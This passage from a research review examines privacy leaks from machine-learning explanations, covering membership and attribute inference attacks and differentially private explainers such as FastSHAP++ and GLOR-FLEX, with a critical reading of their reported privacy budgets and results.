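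These results are relevant to LORE, which returns counterfactual rules. Using only an applicant's explanation, an attacker could measure how much the applicant's record would have to change to satisfy such a rule. REVEAL attacks the surrogate and does not use this distance. REVEAL's low results for LORE therefore leave open whether LORE's explanations would withstand the newer attack.

Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, compared an attacker who had only a model's outputs with one who also had counterfactuals. The model used brain-signal measurements to predict whether a person's eyes were open. Counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent but barely raised its precision, from 70 to 71 per cent. They report the same rise for recall as for accuracy, but the two figures are identical throughout their results, so they probably averaged recall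 over members and non-members. Their recall is therefore not comparable with REVEAL's. They also do not give the share of members in the test set, so it is hard to tell how far 58 per cent was from guessing.

Adult is the only dataset that allows a direct comparison with REVEAL, and other groups have found almost no leak on it. None of the attacks by Shokri and colleagues in 2019 beat guessing, whether they used explanations or the model's own outputs. Their model was equally accurate on training records and new ones, at 85 per cent, so it showed no sign of overfitting. The counterfactual attacks by Hamdache and colleagues were right in 49 to 51 per cent of cases. Both groups think the small number of variables may be part of the reason. In tests on artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between gradients and membership below about 100 variables. All three REVEAL datasets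 have 30 or fewer, but counterfactuals still helped on the brain-signal data, which had only 14.

REVEAL's attacks on Adult may do no better than guessing, although their figures look much more alarming, with recall of up to 0.81 and precision of about 0.80 when the attacker has noisy data. In that setting, precision stays between 0.78 and 0.82 for every attack on the black boxes and TREPAN's trees, while recall ranges from 0.53 to 0.81. Guessing would produce the same pattern if about 80 per cent of the test records were members. This explanation is plausible because ALOA's accuracy on balanced Adult data was close to chance for models that generalised well. If so, TREPAN's trees led the attacks to label more people as members without making them any better at telling members from non-members.

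## Can explanation and privacy be designed together?

Monreale and her co-authors argue that designers should treat explanation and privacy as joint requirements from the start, rather than fixing an explainer's privacy leaks later. The group has developed two explainers this way, GLOR-FLEX and FastSHAP++. Only FastSHAP++ has a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and the resulting loss in explanation quality varies greatly between datasets.

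### From privacy by design to private explanations

The view comes from privacy by design, the principle that engineers should build privacy protection into a technology from the start. Ann Cavoukian developed it in the 1990s as Ontario's privacy commissioner. Monreale took up the principle in her doctoral dissertation, and a 2014 article she wrote on the subject with Giannotti and three others is among the ten top publications in her CV.

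In that article, she and her co-authors ask designers to begin by specifying the personal data involved, the attack they expect and the questions the analysis has to answer. They thought combining measurable privacy with useful results was feasible only for a known purpose. For example, they wanted to find groups of similar journeys in a week of GPS traces from 17,000 cars in Milan. For this purpose, they could replace exact positions with larger areas and still find the groups.

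The same reasoning applies to explanations. A rejected applicant needs to know the main reasons for the refusal and what she could change. She has little use for the exact repayment rate among past customers at the end of every branch, but an attacker may find it helpful. A lender that first decided what the explanation was for could leave those rates out.

*Privacy by Design for Mobility Data Analytics* (Pratesi, Monreale and Pedreschi, 2018) applied the approach to data from many separate vehicles. Noise protects each vehicle's movement data before a central station collects and analyses it. The noise provides differential privacy, which sets a bound on how much the presence of one record can change the probability of any output. FastSHAP++ later also combined distributed data with differential privacy.

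Explanation became part of the programme in 2022, when Naretto and colleagues followed their first results on global explainers with a call for "solutions that enable the simultaneous satisfaction of more than one value". In the 2025 article, Naretto and colleagues described a "delicate balance" between explainability and privacy and said they would work on explanations that protect privacy. They planned to assess the explainer SHAP when privacy protection is applied either to the data or to the model's training.

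Monreale's solo statements are brief. In her abstract for a talk in the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's SORS/WomenInBSC series, she calls it particularly important to guarantee both interpretable reasoning and privacy protection. In her abstract for the University of Florence's InterConnect webinar (2024), she asks how explainability may help privacy awareness and whether explanations can jeopardise privacy. She doesn't describe a method in either abstract, and the more detailed position is in her co-authored papers.

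### Explanations that support privacy

Expert, the system from Naretto's thesis, shows how an explanation can help people protect themselves. Someone who follows a woman for an afternoon might see her visit a shopping centre, a park and a station. If only one person in a supposedly anonymous dataset made all three stops, the observer can look up everywhere else she went. Measuring this risk for everyone takes a lot of computation and has to be redone when new data arrive.

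As Naretto describes it, Expert trains a model to classify people as having high or low privacy risk from their mobility data, so a new person gets an assessment immediately. Because the model is a black box, an explainer identifies the reasons for each classification, and Expert highlights the risky areas on a map. A user might learn that most of her risk comes from visits to one remote address and stop sharing her location there. Companies that hold mobility data can use the same results to see how exposed their users are overall. Monreale co-authored a 2020 paper on Expert, one of three about the system. Expert's explanations also need protection, because its model is trained on people's journeys.

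### How FastSHAP++ protects training records

FastSHAP++ explains models that many parties train together. Suppose 50 banks want a joint lending model but are not allowed to share customer records. In federated learning, the banks are clients of a central server, which sends a model to some of them. Each of those banks trains the model further on its own records and returns only the updated weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The server averages the weights, counting banks with more records more heavily, and sends out the result for the next round. The records never leave the banks, but the weights still depend on them. Naretto and Monreale point out in their slides that membership inference remains possible.

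The explanations are SHAP values, which measure how much each variable contributed to one prediction. Suppose the model puts an average applicant's chance of approval at 0.60. Knowing only one applicant's income lowers it to 0.50, knowing only her debts lowers it to 0.40, and knowing both lowers it to 0.35. Income lowers the chance by 0.10 if we consider it first and by 0.05 if we consider it after debts. SHAP averages the two, so income contributes −0.075. By the same method debts contribute −0.175, and the two contributions add up to the full drop of 0.25. The number of combinations of variables doubles with each additional variable, so 12 variables have 4,096.

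SHAP also needs reference records to supply values for the variables it treats as unknown, and the server in federated learning has none. Some earlier methods required clients to send reference data to the server, and another required every client to see each record that needed an explanation. *Differentially Private FastSHAP for Federated Learning Model Explainability* (2025), by Bonsignori, Corbucci, Naretto and Monreale, presents FastSHAP++ as the first explainer that avoids both requirements.

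FastSHAP++ adapts FastSHAP, in which a neural network learns to estimate SHAP values in a single step. The black box is one of three networks in the pipeline. The second is a surrogate that imitates the black box when some variables are hidden, because most black boxes cannot handle missing values. Unlike TREPAN's tree, this surrogate is not readable, and it serves only to train the third network, the explainer. The explainer never sees correct SHAP values. It learns by reducing

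error = (change in the surrogate's prediction when it sees a set of variables instead of none − sum of those variables' contributions)²

over many records and many sets of variables.

All three networks learn from the clients' records, so Bonsignori and colleagues protect all three with differential privacy. At each training step, the algorithm limits the influence of any one record and adds random noise. For any set of outputs, the guarantee is

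P(output with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The privacy budget, ε, sets the main bound, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding it. The guarantee covers single records, so a customer with several records in the data has weaker protection.

The black box and the surrogate each have a budget of 1, and the group tried five budgets between 0.1 and 5 for the explainer. Budgets add up when several networks learn from the same records:

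total ε = 1 + 1 + (0.1 to 5) = 2.1 to 7

The total matters even for someone who receives only the explainer, because the explainer learned from the surrogate, which learned from the black box.

The δ values also add up under the group's own rule. Each of the three networks has a δ of 0.001 on the Dutch dataset, so the total should be 0.003, but Bonsignori and colleagues report 0.001. A more serious weakness is that they set δ at roughly one divided by the number of records the smallest client holds. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record from each client would satisfy that condition. FastSHAP++ does not do this, but a convincing guarantee would need a much smaller δ. The sum also leaves out preparatory steps, such as tuning the networks' settings, which should count if they used the protected records.

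### What the noise costs

The group tested FastSHAP++ on three datasets about people's work and income. They divided the 60,420 records in Dutch among 50 clients. ACSIncome and ACSEmployment come from the American Community Survey, and the US states and Puerto Rico were the 51 clients. Noise lowered the black box's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.82 on Dutch and from 0.80 to 0.74 on ACSEmployment, and left it at 0.77 on ACSIncome.

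Bonsignori and colleagues measured how the noise in the surrogate and explainer affects explanations by comparing FastSHAP++ with a version that had no noise in either. Both versions explain the same private black box. The table gives their rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the variables in the same order of importance and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The third column gives the highest recall any membership inference attack could reach at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The group does not calculate this limit, but it follows from the definition of differential privacy, under which recall cannot exceed e^ε × false-positive rate + δ. At a total ε of 7, this formula gives more than 100 per cent, so the figure in that row is calculated from the definition with its two sides exchanged.

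| ε, explainer | ε, total | Highest possible recall | Rank correlation, Dutch | Rank correlation, ACSIncome | Rank correlation, ACSEmployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 8% | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 55% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 7 | 99.9% | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| no noise | no limit | 100% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

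Bonsignori and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between explanation quality and privacy is good, particularly when the explainer's ε is at least 1. The strongest evidence comes from the ACSIncome dataset. At ε = 1 the model is as accurate as before, and on average 74 per cent of the five most important variables match and affect the prediction in the same direction. The explanations for ACSEmployment match almost as well, but the model loses six points of accuracy.

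The judgement does not hold for the Dutch dataset. At ε = 1, an average of three of the five most important variables match, and only slightly more than two also have effects in the same direction. Two lists of five drawn at random from the dataset's 12 variables would share about two. If a lender's explanations were this unreliable, many rejected applicants would receive the wrong reasons.

The group argues in its defence that noise in the explainer does negligible further damage on the Dutch dataset once ε reaches 1. This is true only because noise in the surrogate has already done most of the damage, as the last row of the table shows. Bonsignori and colleagues suspect that the Dutch clients have too little data, which is plausible because each has about 1,200 records and noise matters less when a model learns from more.

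The group also reports that quality improves on every dataset as protection weakens. On ACSEmployment, however, all six quality measures are worse at ε = 5, where protection is weaker, than at ε = 1. This may be due to chance differences between training runs. If so, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

The private explanations compare better on faithfulness, which measures how well the contributions match the black box's actual behaviour. At ε = 1, the private and non-private versions differed by 0.17 on Dutch and ACSEmployment and by 0.07 on ACSIncome. Two explanations can rank variables differently and still describe a model about equally well, for example when several variables carry similar information. That would make the result for Dutch less worrying, though an applicant who wants to know what to change still needs the right variables.

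It is harder to say how much privacy the noise adds. At a total ε of 7 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, and even at 3 it permits an attack that finds a fifth of the members with few false alarms. Real attacks usually fall far short of such limits, but Bonsignori and colleagues did not attack the finished explainer, with or without noise, so they cannot tell how exposed the records are or how much the noise helped. They could use REVEAL on the surrogate, which returns predictions like any other classifier, but the SHAP values would need a different attack.

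Some of the privacy budget may be unnecessary. Oksuz and colleagues cite the rule that an explanation computed only from a differentially private model cannot weaken that model's guarantee. LORE works from the black box's decisions on artificial records, so it could explain a private black box without raising the total budget above 1, provided that any information it uses about the variables' ranges and distributions is public. FastSHAP++ uses the clients' records again for the surrogate and once more for the explainer, and each use adds to the total.

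### Sharing rules and synthetic records instead

*GLOR-FLEX*, a 2024 paper by Haffar, Naretto, Monreale and two others, proposes a way to build a global explainer for a federated model using synthetic records and no noise. Each client grows a TREPAN tree on its own records and turns it into rules, such as "if income is below €20,000 and debts are above €10,000, refuse". The client also fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes its records as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and draws 1,000 synthetic records from it. The server uses these to test the clients' rules, merges similar rules and discards those that imitate the model poorly.

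The merged rules agreed with the global model in 85 per cent of cases on the Adult dataset, 77 per cent on records of physical activity and 96 per cent on artificial data, with data divided evenly among four clients and at the setting the group recommends. On Adult, this required 1,174 rules. Haffar and colleagues intend the rules for experts and argue that a complex model needs many of them, but nobody could read that many as a single explanation.

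GLOR-FLEX offers no formal privacy guarantee. Haffar and colleagues keep the trees on the clients' computers because a tree could help a membership inference attack. But each client sends a rule for every path through its tree, and together these rules make the same decisions as the tree. Limiting the trees' depth probably protects privacy more than keeping them local, because shorter rules tend to cover more people. The synthetic records also carry a risk, because some will closely resemble real customers if the mixture places a cluster around a few unusual ones.

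In GLOR-FLEX, no real record leaves a client, but the trees and the synthetic records both derive from private data. Naretto and Monreale's summary in their slides, "No private data exploited in the procedure", is therefore too strong. Haffar and colleagues left a study of the privacy risks to future work, and REVEAL's later results for TREPAN make that study more urgent.

A side experiment by Haffar and colleagues suggests a design that would be easier to protect. They grew a single TREPAN tree on the server using only the synthetic records. It agreed with the model less often, in 64 per cent of cases on Adult and 88 per cent on the artificial data, but it needed only 31 rules for Adult. If the clients generated their synthetic records with differential privacy and the model were also private, the tree would be protected too, with no further loss of privacy. They did not try this.

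### What each defence leaves open

A company can also alter explanations just before releasing them, without retraining the model. In DeepLeak, Benhmida and colleagues tested this on 15 explanation methods for image classifiers. They limited extreme scores, hid some scores or added noise. According to Oksuz and colleagues, these defences reduced membership leakage by between 46.5 and 95 per cent and reduced usefulness by an average of at most 3.3 per cent.

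These figures are not directly comparable with those for FastSHAP++, although they look much better. DeepLeak's reductions apply to the attacks that Benhmida and colleagues ran, and a new attack might do better. The limits for FastSHAP++ in the table above hold against every membership inference attack, including new ones. The usefulness figures are not comparable either, because the two studies use different measures and different kinds of data.

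Oksuz and colleagues argue that each defence covers only some of the ways an attacker can obtain an explanation. Altering the lender's official explanations does not stop someone from querying the model and building their own. Limiting queries slows that person down but is useless once the lender has published a tree. Defences can also leave some outputs unprotected, as MemGuard does by disguising a model's confidence scores but not its explanations. Attacks that used the explanations still ranked a random member above a random non-member about 87 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

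Differentially private training covers more of these routes, because its guarantee holds however the attacker gets the model's outputs. However, it protects only the people in the training data. The rejected applicant is usually not one of them, and her own explanation can reveal the details she submitted. In a linear model, the SHAP value is

contribution = weight × (her value − average value)

Suppose each additional €1,000 of income raises the score by 0.01 and the average income is €30,000. If an explanation shows that a person's income contributed −0.10 to her score, it reveals that she earns €20,000. Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar attack on more complex models, including commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits made-up records, learns how their values relate to the explanations, and then uses someone else's explanation to infer that person's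 data.

FastSHAP++ reduces this risk in one respect by giving every client a copy of the finished explainer, so a bank can explain a decision without sending the applicant's record to anyone. But no privacy budget protects the explanation the bank produces. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as sensitive data, with encryption, restricted access and limits on how long a company may keep them.
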